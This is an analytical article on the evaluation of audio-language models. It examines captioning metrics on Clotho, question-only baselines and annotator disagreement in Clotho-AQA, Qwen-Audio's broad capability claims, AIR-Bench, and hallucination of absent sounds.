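Progress on Clotho seems slow. Audio Flamingo Next reached a CIDEr of 0.52 in 2026. If its SPICE were close to Qwen-Audio's, its SPIDEr would be about 0.33, roughly the level of the 2023 winner. Qwen-Audio, a general audio-language model, scored lower than specialised systems from 2021. Xu and colleagues' survey lists one of these with a CIDEr of 0.482 and a SPICE of 0.133, for a SPIDEr of 0.308.

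The gap between models and people is hard to interpret because it combines errors about the sound with differences in wording. Labbé and colleagues examined the candidate captions that their system generated before selecting one. On AudioCaps, the selected captions had an average SPIDEr of 0.401. Taking the highest-scoring of 100 candidates for each clip raised the average to 0.953, far above the human figure. This selection is not a fair test because it uses the references, but most of the candidates described the same events in slightly different words. Much of a low score can therefore come from using different words than the annotators did.

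The last row of the table is similarly ambiguous. A language model given only a classifier's list of sounds scored a third as high on Clotho as the compact model. Labels alone may leave out too much of the scene, or the language model, which worked from a prompt, may have written in a different style from Clotho's annotators.

### The cost of detail

Recent models can write much longer captions than Clotho's, which average about 11 words. *Closing the Verification Loop* (Ma, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a collection whose captions average 491.5 words, for clips of about a minute. A model that wrote even a tenth as much would score very badly on Clotho, however accurate it was.

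The main reason is that the version of CIDEr used in DCASE, CIDEr-D, has an explicit penalty for length. With c as the number of words in the caption and r as the number in the reference, it multiplies their similarity by:

exp(−(c − r)² / 72)

For an 11-word reference, a 17-word caption keeps 61% of its similarity score, a 23-word caption keeps 14%, and a 31-word caption keeps 0.4%. Longer references reduce the penalty for long captions, but Clotho's have at most 20 words, and the 31-word caption would still keep only 19% against a 20-word reference. The penalty also applies to captions that are too short, so models can score higher by learning the typical length of a Clotho caption.

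SPICE has no length penalty, but details that aren't in the reference lower a caption's precision. In the earlier example, the bare caption "rain falls on a roof" scored 0.75. A caption that contained all five items in the reference and ten other true ones would have 100% recall but 33% precision, for a score of 0.5.

A language model used as a judge has the same problem if it is given only the reference captions. *AudioCapBench* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 commercial models on 1,000 clips of sounds, music and speech, including 200 from Clotho and 200 from AudioCaps. GPT-4.1 scored each caption from 0 to 10 for accuracy, completeness and freedom from hallucination. It received the human captions but not the audio, and its instructions were to count anything the references didn't support as hallucination. If a model correctly mentioned a distant car that all five annotators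 had left out, the car would therefore count as a hallucination.

Gemini 3 Pro had the best overall score and the highest score for completeness, 6.39, but scored only 5.42 for freedom from hallucination. GPT-4o's audio version scored lower for completeness, at 5.12, but higher for freedom from hallucination, at 6.30. The smaller GPT-4o mini had the best hallucination score, 7.90, because its captions were so brief and generic that they contained little the judge could mark as hallucinated, but it scored 1.63 for accuracy. The judge's ranking also differed from those of the word-matching metrics, with Gemini 3 Flash first on METEOR and BLEU but fifth on the judge's overall score.

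Qiu and colleagues conclude that detailed descriptions are more likely to contain fabrications. Their scores don't measure how much of the detail was false, but some of it probably was. Ma and colleagues report that models trained on existing collections of long captions describe sounds that aren't in the recording and get speakers' genders wrong. They attribute these errors mainly to how the models write descriptions rather than to how they perceive audio. Qwen2.5-Omni correctly answered 75.0% of questions about details in recordings when it chose from a list of options, but only 25.8% when it had to produce the details itself.

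Telling a true detail from an invented one requires either the recording or much fuller references. Niu, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide fuller references in *MECAT*. They argue that references like Clotho's are so generic that "a dog is barking and people are talking" would fit both a playful bark in a park and a defensive one during an argument. They also found that FENSE does little to distinguish vague captions from detailed ones. Their benchmark has 18 references per clip, covering speech, music, other sounds and recording quality, and their metric gives less credit for phrases that would fit many clips. But AI models wrote these references, partly from a description by Audio Flamingo 2, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Audio Flamingo 2 could get credit for them.

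## Clotho-AQA: one-word answers about everyday sounds

Clotho-AQA pairs 1,991 recordings from Clotho with questions that call for a one-word answer, such as "yes" or "rain". Researchers have used it since 2022 to test audio question answering. Its makers trained one version of their model on the questions alone, and it did about as well as the version that also received the recordings. A good score on this dataset therefore doesn't necessarily show that a model used the sound.

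### Six questions per recording

Samuel Lipping and three colleagues at Tampere University, two of whom had also made Clotho, took clips from that dataset, which had already been filtered to remove most speech and music. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk wrote six questions for each clip, and three other workers answered each question. Four of the six are yes-or-no questions, two meant to be answered "yes" and two "no". The other two call for a different single word, such as an animal or a number. Tampere University's *Clotho-AQA dataset*, the official download page, lists 35,838 question-answer pairs. The files also include the annotators' confidence scores.

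Different people wrote and answered the questions, so the reference answer may not be the one the question writer had in mind. A writer who mistakes rattling plastic for a fire might ask "Is the fire indoors?", and the people who answer must still choose "yes" or "no".

Like Clotho's captions, the questions don't cover what people in the recordings say, though they can cover whether someone is talking. The one-word format also rules out most questions about causes.

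*Multi-Scale Attention for Audio Question Answering* (2023) reports splits of 1,174 clips for training, 344 for development and 473 for testing. The test split therefore has 1,892 yes-or-no questions and 946 single-word questions.

### The question without the recording

The 2022 models were small neural classifiers, not language models. One answered "yes" or "no", and the other picked a word from a list of 828 answers. The Tampere team compared versions that received different inputs.

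| Test questions | Question and recording | Question only | Recording only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word | 54.2% | 55.7% | 3.2% |
| Yes or no, all | 62.7% | 63.5% | – |
| Yes or no, all three annotators agree | 73.1% | 71.8% | – |

The recording helped only on the yes-or-no questions that all three annotators had answered the same way, and only by 1.3 percentage points. That is at most about 25 questions, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The slight advantage of the question-only versions in the other two rows could easily be due to chance too.

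Some questions give away their answers. "What animal is chirping?" suggests a bird. Yes-or-no questions can do this less obviously. A worker writing a question with the answer "no" has to think of a sound that isn't in the recording, and may choose something more unusual than for a "yes" question. A classifier trained on thousands of such questions could learn this pattern.

The classifiers may have been bad at extracting what they needed from the sound, and a better model might gain more from it, so the results don't show that the recordings are useless for answering the questions. The 3.2% for the recording alone is weak evidence on this point, because a model that detects rain and traffic but doesn't receive the question has no basis for choosing between "rain", "two" and "outside".

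### Borrowed from tests about photographs

The no-audio baseline follows a control from visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a photograph. Models that never received the photograph still did well, for example by answering "tennis" whenever a question asked which sport people were playing. One remedy was to pair each question with two similar photographs that had different answers, so that the question alone did not determine the answer. *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* (2026), which examines how much newer audio tests depend on the audio, also cites an older version of the control from language inference. In that task, a model judges whether one sentence follows from another, and the control hides one of them.

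Clotho-AQA's question-only classifiers were trained on the dataset, so they could learn its patterns, such as which numbers are usually correct. A general language model without that training relies on common sense instead and may score lower. A low score from such a model without audio therefore doesn't rule out patterns that a model trained on the dataset could exploit.

Benchmark makers can also use the control to choose their questions. The organisers of a 2026 audio question answering competition gave models silent audio and measured how plausible each answer option looked without the recording. They added a common-sense check by a language model and a human review, and removed questions that could be answered from the text alone. *Summary of DCASE 2026 Task 5* (2026) reports that 3,000 questions passed and that the best of 36 submissions answered 58.33% of them correctly. Every system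 got the same 233 questions wrong. Independent guesses are unlikely to produce this overlap, so the systems probably share a weakness, or some of the reference answers are wrong.

A stronger language model than the ones used for this filter might still answer the remaining questions from the text alone. The filter also makes the test less like ordinary use, where the most plausible answer is often right.

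A finer control removes one sound from a recording and leaves the rest. If a model still reports a dog in a street scene after the barking is removed, its earlier correct "yes" did not depend on the barking. *Right Answers, Inconsistent Evidence* (2026) audits audio-language models this way, asking whether a given type of sound is present. When the sound was present, Qwen2-Audio answered "yes" 74.4% of the time and Audio Flamingo 3 did so 60.4% of the time.

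### How far people agree

Of the 946 single-word questions in Clotho-AQA's test split, all three annotators gave the same answer to 203, and exactly two agreed on 381. All three gave different answers to the other 362 (38%), so a model's answer to those questions can match at most one annotator.

These counts set a ceiling, which is a calculation and not a published result. Suppose that a scoring program compares the model's answer with each of the three human answers separately. The best possible answer matches all three on the first group of questions, two on the second and one on the third:

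(203 × 3 + 381 × 2 + 362 × 1) / (946 × 3) = 1,733 / 2,838 ≈ 61%

Even a model that always gave the annotators' most common answer to each question would therefore score only 61%. People would score much lower, at about 35%, because two annotators picked at random agree on every question in the first group, a third of the time in the second and never in the third.

The same reasoning applies to yes-or-no questions, but the maximum score is higher because at least two of three people always agree. If all three agree on a share u of the questions, the maximum is (2 + u)/3, or 90% if u is 70%.

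Some of the disagreement is only about wording. One annotator writes "bird" and another "birds", or one gives a general word and another a specific one. The Tampere researchers later released a revised dataset that deals with such cases, but cleaning can't remove real differences in what people heard or in how they understood a vague question.

### A score that is hard to explain

In the 2022 single-word results, the question-only classifier scored 55.7%. If the scoring counted every human answer separately, that was about nine tenths of the maximum possible score. The classifier would then have matched the annotators far more often than they matched each other, even though only the annotators had the recordings.

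The question-only classifier's top-five accuracy is even stranger. It scored 96.8% on this measure, which counts an answer as correct if it is among the model's five best guesses. That leaves only about 91 misses among 2,838 human answers. Even if every miss fell on the 362 questions where all three people disagreed, the classifier's five guesses would have had to include at least 995 of the 1,086 answers to those questions. *Multi-Scale Attention for Audio Question Answering* counts 801 different words among the test answers, so the classifier could not have done this by repeating a few common ones.

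Nobody seems to have explained the figure. The team may have scored a filtered set of answers, the training and test questions may overlap more than the splits suggest, or there may be an error in the evaluation. The single-word results are therefore weak evidence about the dataset. The yes-or-no results are more plausible, and they also indicate that the 2022 classifiers gained little or nothing from the sound.

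### Scores since 2022

A model with a different architecture raised the score on yes-or-no questions to 68.3% in 2023. Later that year, Chu and colleagues reported 74.9% for Qwen-Audio on these questions and 57.9% on what they call the test set. They called this the best result to date and compared it with the Tampere team's 62.7% and 54.2%, but not with the question-only scores. Qwen-Audio's lead on single-word questions would shrink from 3.7 points to 2.2 if it were compared with the question-only score.

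The comparison may not be valid, because Chu and colleagues don't say which questions the 57.9% covers. If it averages all six questions per clip, the score on the single-word questions alone would be about 24%. That would be far below the 2022 classifier's score but less surprising, given how often people disagree.

The next table groups newer results by question type. *Audio Flamingo 3* (2025) compares NVIDIA's model with Qwen2.5-Omni, and *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) presents two Alibaba models that output a probability instead of text.

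| Questions | System | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | Question-only classifier, 2022 | 63.5% |
| | Qwen-Audio, 2023 | 74.9% |
| | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Jev-Tiny, 2026 | 69.7% |
| | Qwen-Audio-3.1-Jev, 2026 | 77.1% |
| Unanimous | Question-only classifier, 2022 | 71.8% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni, 2025 | 89.2% |
| | Audio Flamingo 3, 2025 | 91.1% |
| Single-word | Question-only classifier, 2022 | 55.7% |
| | Qwen2.5-Omni, 2025 | 52.6% |
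| | Audio Flamingo 3, 2025 | 56.2% |

On unanimous questions, Audio Flamingo 3 is 19 points ahead of the classifier that never received the sound. It probably uses the recordings, because better guessing is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Confirming this would require testing Audio Flamingo 3 itself without the audio, since its language model has learned far more about which sounds occur together than a small classifier has. On single-word questions, it is only half a point ahead. The doubts about the 55.7% make that lead hard to interpret, but the comparison doesn't clearly show progress.

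Accuracy hides a weakness in the smaller Jev model. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* also reports the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability of "yes" and the correct answer, counted as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". Lower is better, and a program that always answers 50% gets 0.25. The smaller model is right on 69.7% of the questions, but its Brier score is 0.234, barely better than always answering 50%. It must often be confident when it is wrong. The larger model gets 0.176.

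Scores for the same model also differ between papers. Han, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous Audio Thinking for Large Audio Language Models*, found 80.1% for Audio Flamingo 3 and 84.7% for Qwen2.5-Omni, the reverse of the order in the table. They required an exact match with the reference and limited responses to eight tokens, so a model that began with "Based on the recording" could reach the limit before giving its answer. The *Audio Flamingo 3* paper also accepts answers that a CLAP model matches to the correct label.

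Han's team raised the two scores to 85.3% and 87.2% by training the models to reproduce the output of several specialised audio models before they answer. The training data included 11,662 examples from Clotho-AQA, so some of the gain may come from practice with this dataset's questions and one-word format.

*Audio Flamingo* (2024) reports results for a third group, questions with numerical answers. The model's accuracy on these was 10.4% higher than earlier systems', which the paper takes as a sign that it is better at counting sounds. But the model had also trained on data from the same source, and if "two" is the usual answer to "How many times does the dog bark?", a model can improve by learning that. Testing the model on the questions without the audio would help to show how much of the gain came from learning common answers rather than from counting.

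Some developers seem to be dropping Clotho-AQA. Ghosh and colleagues do not list it among the tests for Audio Flamingo Next, although the previous version was tested on it.

### Testing for sounds that aren't there

Half of Clotho-AQA's yes-or-no questions are supposed to have the answer "no", so researchers can also use them to check whether a model claims to hear absent sounds. *TAD* (2026) uses them to test a method that adjusts how a model chooses its words so that its answers depend more on the audio. It scores the models by F1, apparently with "no" as the positive class.

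With Qwen2-Audio, the method reached an F1 of 0.816 with competitive accuracy. With Google's smaller Gemma-3n, this method and a similar one raised recall from 0.470 to at least 0.844, but precision and accuracy fell because the model answered "no" more often. Gemma-3n's F1 rose to 0.650 with one method and 0.658 with the other, which *TAD* describes as clear gains.

A program that answers "no" to everything would do slightly better. If half the right answers are "no", its precision is 50% and its recall 100%, for an F1 of 0.667. Gemma's higher F1 is therefore poor evidence that it makes better use of the recordings.

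### Grading a sentence against one word

A language model may reply with a whole sentence to a question that calls for one word. Suppose the question is "What is falling on the roof?" and the three annotators answered "rain", "rain" and "water". The table shows how three possible replies score under four rules.

| Rule | "rain" | "water" | "Rain is falling." |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match with each answer, averaged | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
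| Exact match with the majority answer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Exact match with any answer | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language model as judge | 1 | Depends on the judge | 1 |

Papers differ in how they score answers. *Solla* (2025) accepts exact matches, passes all other answers to a language model, and reports separate scores for all questions and for unanimous ones. *Task-Aware Answer Preservation under Audio Compression for Large Audio Language Models* (2026) accepts any of the official answers and uses one question with a single-word answer for each of the 473 test clips. Accepting any official answer raises the highest possible score from 61% to 100% without any change in the model. It also gives full credit for an answer that only one person in three gave, and that answer may be wrong.

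Another way to handle disagreement is to keep only questions with a majority answer. This leaves 584 of the 946 single-word test questions and again makes a perfect score possible. But it drops the recordings people found hardest to interpret, so the remaining questions are probably easier than the full set.

In *AURA Score*, Dixit, Deshmukh and Raj (2025) tested how well automatic metrics agree with people about free-form answers. They sampled questions that had a majority answer from Clotho-AQA, and other questions from a second dataset with longer answers. They collected about 10,000 replies from four audio-language models, and five people marked each reply as correct or incorrect. The table shows the correlation between each metric and these judgements on the Clotho-AQA questions, where 1 is perfect agreement.

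| Metric | Yes or no | Single-word |
|---|---|---|
| SPICE | −0.01 | 0.43 |
| BLEU | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| FENSE | 0.37 | 0.47 |
| Language model as judge | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| AURA | 0.81 | 0.65 |

The captioning metrics work poorly on yes-or-no questions because they don't take the question into account. If the question is "Is there a dog barking?" and the reference answer is "yes", a person would mark the reply "A dog is barking" as correct, but it has no words in common with the reference.

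AURA, the metric that Dixit and colleagues propose, has two parts. A language model receives the question, the reference and the reply, explains its reasoning, and rates the reply as incorrect, partly correct or correct. It also turns the question and reply into a statement, such as "A dog is barking", and a CLAP model measures how well the statement fits the recording. With w as the weight of this second check, the score is:

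AURA = normalised(S_LLM + w × S_AE)

S_LLM is 0, 0.5 or 1. S_AE is 1 if the recording supports the statement, 0 if the result is unclear and −1 if the recording contradicts it. Normalising puts the total on a scale from 0 to 1.

Most of the improvement on yes-or-no questions seems to come from the instructions to the judge. In a separate comparison, adding one worked example raised the correlation from 0.60 to 0.77. Dixit and colleagues report that the check against the recording adds only a little, and that the system that does the check is right about half the time on its own benchmark. AURA therefore depends mainly on the reference. Because the team left out questions without a majority answer, the results don't show how well AURA would grade the 38% of single-word test questions on which all three people disagreed.

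## From twelve separate scores to a claim of universal understanding

In 2023, Chu and colleagues reported Qwen-Audio's scores on 12 datasets and concluded that the model had "universal audio understanding abilities". No single score could support so broad a conclusion, so the claim depends on the scores together. Later tests give reasons to doubt it. Two models with nearly the same error rate on LibriSpeech can differ by almost 20 percentage points on other basic tasks, and a model that describes sounds as well as a specialised system may also report sounds that aren't there.

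### The scorecard

The table gives one result for each dataset, with the best earlier result that Chu and colleagues list for comparison.

| Task | Dataset | Qwen-Audio | Best earlier result listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| English recognition | LibriSpeech test-clean | 2.0% WER | 2.1% |
| Mandarin recognition | AISHELL-1 | 1.3% | 1.9% |
| Mandarin recognition | AISHELL-2, iPhone | 3.1% | 2.9% |
| Speech translation | CoVoST2, English to German | 25.1 BLEU | 18.6 |
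| Timing of words | Industrial data | 51.5 ms error | 60.3 ms |
| Emotion | MELD | 55.7% | 54.2% |
| Captioning | Clotho | 0.288 SPIDEr | 0.271 |
| Questions about sounds | Clotho-AQA, yes or no | 74.9% | 64.5% |
| Places | CochlScene | 79.5% | 66.9% |
| Places | TUT2017 | 64.9% | 35.3% |
| Vocal sounds | VocalSound | 92.9% | 60.4% |
| Musical notes | NSynth, instrument | 78.8% | 50.1% |

Some of the comparisons flatter Qwen-Audio. On VocalSound, it scores 32 points higher than Pengi, another general model, but only about two points higher than the 90.5% that the VocalSound paper reported for a small classifier in 2022.

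This table supports a claim of universal understanding only if the tasks are a fair sample of what hearing involves, each score measures the ability in its name, and a model with these separate skills can combine them or apply them to something new.

The 12 datasets are a lopsided sample. Six contain speech, and five of those test only the words or their timing. Music appears only as single notes. None of the datasets tests whether a model can tell where a sound comes from or what happened earlier in a long meeting.

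Previous sections gave reasons to doubt that the scores measure what their names suggest. On Clotho-AQA, for example, the best earlier yes-or-no score in the table is only one point higher than the 63.5% scored by a classifier that never received the recordings.

The scorecard also doesn't measure how the model handles unfamiliar tasks. Chu and colleagues trained Qwen-Audio on about 30 tasks, including every task in the table. They kept the evaluation data out of training and did no extra training for individual tests. The scores therefore show that the model can perform familiar tasks on unseen recordings, but universal understanding would seem to require more than that.

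Chu and colleagues' account of the training also suggests that the skills don't combine by themselves. They write that simply mixing the datasets causes interference between tasks, because the labels differ in focus, detail and format. They therefore put tags before each answer to specify the language, the kind of task and the form of the output. They did find some transfer between tasks. When they added training on the timing of spoken words, accuracy rose from 56.5% to 57.9% on Clotho-AQA and from 70.3% to 72.1% on questions about music. These gains are small and come from comparing a single pair of models.

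### AIR-Bench

In *AIR-Bench*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2024) argue that developers had tested audio-language models mainly on separate basic tasks and relied on selected examples to show that the models could converse. Several of the AIR-Bench team work at Alibaba, including Yunfei Chu, first author of the Qwen-Audio report.

Their benchmark has two parts. The basic part has about 19,000 multiple-choice questions in 19 tasks, nine on speech, four on other sounds and six on music. Most questions have four options, but those in two of the speech tasks have only two, so random guessing would score about 27% on average.

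The other part has about 2,000 open questions, 400 of them about mixed recordings. Each of these recordings combines a voice with music or another sound, and the loudness and timing vary. One question is about which sound accompanies a male speaker in his twenties, so the model has to judge both the voice and the background.

GPT-4 wrote the open questions and reference answers, then graded each model's answer from 1 to 10. It could not process sound, so it worked from transcripts, captions and labels. It graded every answer twice, with the reference answer and the model's answer in the opposite order the second time, because the order affected the scores. When people compared two models' answers to the same question, GPT-4 generally agreed with them more than 70% of the time.

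AIR-Bench is less independent of the older tests than its size suggests. It draws on nine of the 12 datasets on Qwen-Audio's scorecard, leaving out only the two AISHELL sets and the industrial data. Any flaws in the shared recordings or labels can therefore affect both sets of results.

| System | Basic tasks | Open questions | Open questions, mixed recordings only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio Turbo | 57.8% | 6.34 | 5.77 |
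| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 54.5% | 6.08 | 5.38 |
| PandaGPT | 40.2% | 4.25 | 2.93 |
| SALMONN | 36.0% | 6.11 | 6.08 |
| NExT-GPT | 31.5% | 4.13 | 2.92 |
| BLSP | 31.4% | 5.33 | 4.52 |
| Macaw-LLM | 30.7% | 1.01 | 1.00 |
| SpeechGPT | 30.0% | 1.15 | 1.14 |
| Whisper and GPT-4 (speech only) | 53.6% | 7.54 | – |

One way to compare the two parts is a rank correlation, which is 1 if they put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. With d as the difference between a model's two ranks and n as the number of models, the formula is:

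ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n(n² − 1))

For the eight audio-language models, the squared rank differences add up to 16, so ρ is 0.81. It is this high partly because Macaw-LLM and SpeechGPT did badly at everything. Without them, ρ falls to 0.60. BLSP and SpeechGPT both score within five points of chance on the basic tasks, but BLSP gets 5.33 on the open questions and SpeechGPT gets 1.15.

Recognition scores are even less informative. SALMONN and Qwen-Audio had WERs of 2.1% and 2.0% on test-clean. SALMONN scored 18.5 points lower than Qwen-Audio-Chat, the conversational version of Qwen-Audio, on AIR-Bench's basic tasks, but the two were level on the open questions. Some of SALMONN's errors probably come from how it answers multiple-choice questions. It got 35.5% on a two-option question about the speaker's gender, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

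Of AIR-Bench's tasks, the mixed recordings, which combine voices with other audio, come closest to testing whether a model can combine skills. Qwen-Audio-Chat beat SALMONN on open questions about speech (6.47 to 6.16) and sounds (6.95 to 6.28), but its lead did not carry over to the mixed recordings, where it lost (5.38 to 6.08). SALMONN was better at music, which half of the mixed recordings contain, and this may explain part of the reversal.

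A broad task label can cover both strong and weak results. Qwen-Audio scored 78.8% for naming the instrument, which its scorecard listed under "music note analysis". AIR-Bench used notes from the same dataset to test pitch and velocity (how hard the player strikes the note). Qwen-Audio-Chat scored 28.6% on pitch and 25.4% on velocity, close to the 25% chance level, although its training had included both.

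The cascade of Whisper and GPT-4, which works only from a transcript, scored 59.5% on emotion recognition, half a point behind the best audio-language model. It also had the highest score on open questions about speech. A high score on either test is therefore weak evidence that a model uses anything in the voice beyond the words.

Converting free text into multiple-choice answers introduces another uncertainty. Simple text matching could find a chosen option in only 31% of Qwen-Audio-Chat's replies and in none of SpeechGPT's, so GPT-4 assigned an option to every reply. Its choices agreed with human raters 98.2% of the time, but the raters had been told to accept GPT-4's choice if a reply matched none of the options, which inflates that figure.

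### Which tests developers still report

Qwen-Audio's developers soon became more critical of the tests they had used. In *Qwen2-Audio Technical Report*, Chu, Xu and colleagues (2024) call many earlier test sets "highly limited" and say they can't adequately reflect real-world performance. They dropped AISHELL-1, Clotho, Clotho-AQA, CochlScene, TUT2017 and NSynth, but kept LibriSpeech, AISHELL-2, CoVoST2, MELD and VocalSound. They also added two speech recognition sets and AIR-Bench's open questions. They say scores on the open questions are closer to users' experience, but give no data to support this.

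Qwen2-Audio scored 6.77 on the mixed recordings. The table in the report lists 6.08 for the first Qwen-Audio, but that was its average on all the open questions. It scored 5.38 on mixed recordings, so the improvement was about twice as large as the table shows.

The older datasets remain in use. In 2026, *Audio Flamingo Next* reported scores on LibriSpeech, Clotho, NonSpeech7k and the broader MMAU. It left out Clotho-AQA, which *Audio Flamingo 3* included in 2025 and *Qwen-Audio-Jev* included in 2026. Developers of Mandarin recognisers at Alibaba, Xiaohongshu and NIO still reported AISHELL-1 scores in 2026.

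### Do the scores rise and fall together?

If one general ability lay behind the different tests, models that did well on one should tend to do well on the others. This is largely true of text benchmarks. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) applies factor analysis to the scores of 156 language models on 10 benchmarks. This method looks for hidden variables that could explain the correlations between tests, and a single factor explained 75% of the variance. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) cites two earlier studies in which the average correlation between pairs of tests was 0.56 in one and 0.73 in the other.

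The evidence for audio is thinner. *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models* (Li, Held and colleagues, 2025) evaluates audio-language models and a transcript cascade on 20 speech datasets. Its results table covers nine systems, enough to calculate how closely their ranking on speech recognition matches their rankings on other tasks.

| Task | Rank correlation with speech recognition |
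|---|---|
| Answering questions about speech | 0.82 |
| Speaker's gender | 0.47 |
| Emotion | 0.38 |
| Following spoken instructions | 0.18 |

With nine systems, a correlation below about 0.7 could easily be due to chance, so only the first correlation is clearly positive. It is also the least surprising, since answering a question about what someone said requires recognizing the words. Qwen-Audio had by far the lowest WER, at 7%, but ranked seventh at following instructions. DiVA ranked second at following instructions with a WER of 83%, probably because it tends to reply to speech instead of transcribing it.

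Li and colleagues report that five principal components, or independent patterns of variation, explain 95% of the differences across the 20 datasets, and conclude that the datasets measure only a few core abilities. This is a weak test, because the scores of nine systems can vary in at most eight such patterns, however many abilities the datasets measure.

In a larger comparison, *RAIL* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models on 32 tasks based on a psychological theory of human abilities. Reasoning and memory scores correlated at 0.80. Scores for auditory processing, which includes judging pitch, rhythm and speech sounds, correlated at only 0.53 with knowledge and 0.51 with efficiency, a measure of how few tokens a model needs to reach a correct answer.

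Within the knowledge tests, scores on six tasks involving speech or music were strongly correlated with each other (0.68 to 0.97), but scores on a test of machine sounds were not correlated with the rest (−0.30 to 0.09). Most models scored close to the chance level of 33% on that test, so the low correlations don't necessarily mean that machine sounds require a separate ability. If nearly every model was guessing, the differences between their scores are mostly noise.

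Jin and colleagues also found a large gap between memory for speech and memory for other sounds. Two Gemini models got a perfect score on short-term memory for speech, but no model scored above 60 on memory for patterns such as environmental sounds and intonation.

A strong correlation between scores on different audio tests would not establish that models have a general ability to hear. Each model contains a language model, and a better language model can raise scores on many tests by making better use of the words or by guessing more plausibly. The eight models in *All That Glitters Is Not Audio* kept 60 to 72% of their accuracy on three benchmarks without the recordings. A factor shared across audio scores could therefore be largely the same one found in text benchmarks.

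An overall average also hides differences between abilities. Jin and colleagues ranked people seventh against the 26 models, but people beat every model at auditory processing. *Dynamic-SUPERB Phase-2* (2024), a collection of 180 tasks, likewise reports that models performed well on specific tasks but generalised poorly across common ones.

Scores may still predict how much people like a voice assistant. In 7,500 comparisons by 484 people, Li and colleagues found no single dataset whose scores closely matched users' preferences among six systems. *Putting HUMANS first* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.85 between scores on a full set of benchmarks and users' ratings of seven models. Both studies cover few models, and user satisfaction does not directly measure how well a model hears. Users in the first study preferred a cascade of Whisper and Llama 3, probably because they mostly wanted facts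 or advice, for which a transcript is enough.

### Good captions and false reports

Kuan, Huang and Lee (2024), in *Understanding Sounds, Missing the Questions*, tested whether skill at one task carries over to a closely related one. They had models describe clips from AudioCaps, then asked the models whether particular sounds were present. A model that can describe a clip accurately should be able to answer such questions.

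In the captions, 27.8% of the objects Qwen-Audio-Chat mentioned were missing from the reference captions and labels, compared with 27.4% for a specialised captioning system. The two systems covered 15.1% and 15.0% of the objects in the references, respectively.

In half of the yes-or-no questions, the sound was present according to the labels, and in the other half it was absent. The researchers chose the absent sounds in three ways: at random, from the most common sounds in the dataset, or from those that most often occur with the sounds in the clip. The table shows results for the first and third methods. The cascade gives ChatGPT the specialised system's caption and Whisper's transcript.

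| System | Accuracy, random | Answers "yes", random | Accuracy, likely companions | Answers "yes", likely companions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-Audio-Chat | 65.0% | 84.3% | 56.0% | 93.5% |
| SALMONN-13B | 67.6% | 81.1% | 60.4% | 88.8% |
| LTU-AS | 51.7% | 57.8% | 50.1% | 59.5% |
| Caption, transcript and ChatGPT | 79.8% | 32.1% | 70.7% | 41.2% |

Qwen-Audio-Chat answered "yes" for nearly every sound that was present, but also for about 70% of absent sounds chosen at random. The figure was 88% for absent sounds likely to occur alongside those present.

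Missing labels in AudioSet may explain some of these errors, since AudioCaps takes its clips from AudioSet. A sound that often accompanies the labelled ones is especially likely to be present without a label. But missing labels can't account for most of the false reports of random sounds, because the cascade was tested with the same labels and wrongly reported only about 2% of those sounds as present. It missed 38% of the sounds that were present, presumably because the captions left them out.

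Kuan and colleagues conclude that the models can process the audio but have trouble with this kind of question. As evidence, they found that adding an instruction to consider the question carefully raised the F1 score of three of the four models by 13 to 28 points. But, as on Clotho-AQA's yes-or-no questions, a program that always answered "no" would get 66.7. Only SALMONN-13B ended up above that level, so the instruction may just have made the other two less likely to say "yes". Either way, the problem did not show up in the captioning scores.

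### Where a sound comes from

According to *The World is Not Mono* (You, Wei and Qu, 2026), most audio-language models treat a recording as a single channel. People judge direction partly from differences between the sounds reaching their two ears, and a single channel contains no such differences. A model could therefore get a perfect score on every dataset on Qwen-Audio's scorecard and still be unable to tell whether a sound came from the left or the right.

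You's team simulated rooms with up to three sound sources, using clips from Clotho and other collections. They wrote 1,000 four-option questions, some about where sounds were and others about what they were or what was happening. The general models received one audio channel, while the team's own model received four, which preserve information about direction.

| Model | Channels | Spatial questions | Other questions |
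|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 49.3% | 78.6% |
| GPT-audio | 1 | 50.4% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-Omni-Flash | 1 | 46.6% | 71.9% |
| The researchers' model | 4 | 66.4% | 76.4% |

The one-channel models beat the 25% chance level on spatial questions partly because loudness and echo contain some information about distance. To isolate the effect of direction, You and colleagues trained one-channel and four-channel versions of their model on the same examples. Accuracy across all questions was 49.3% with one channel and 62.0% with four. It was 28.2% with only the text of the questions.

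The advantage may be smaller outside simulated rooms. On 500 questions about real recordings, the final four-channel model scored 44.0% and Qwen2.5-Omni 40.2%, a gap that could be due to chance. The simulated test also reuses many clips from the model's training data, placed in new positions, which may have made the sounds easier to identify.

### Finding a few seconds in an hour

Most recordings in the benchmarks used to score Qwen-Audio last less than half a minute. *ReListen* (Hsu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3-Omni on two sets of much longer recordings. Those in the part of LongAudioSpan it used last 48 minutes on average, and those in VoiceGiraffe last 35 to 79 minutes. The questions are multiple-choice, mostly with four options, and the answer often depends on a few seconds of audio.

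The researchers gave the same model different inputs. In one condition, the model scored every 20-second window by how likely it was to help answer the question, then answered from the best three. In another, it received the passages that annotators had marked as evidence.

| Input to Qwen3-Omni | LongAudioSpan | VoiceGiraffe |
|---|---|---|
| Question and options only | 43.5% | 34.5% |
| Full recording | 54.6% | 51.4% |
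| Its own transcript of the recording | 59.6% | 52.8% |
| The minute it selected | 53.5% | 62.0% |
| Passages marked by annotators | 72.7% | 74.5% |

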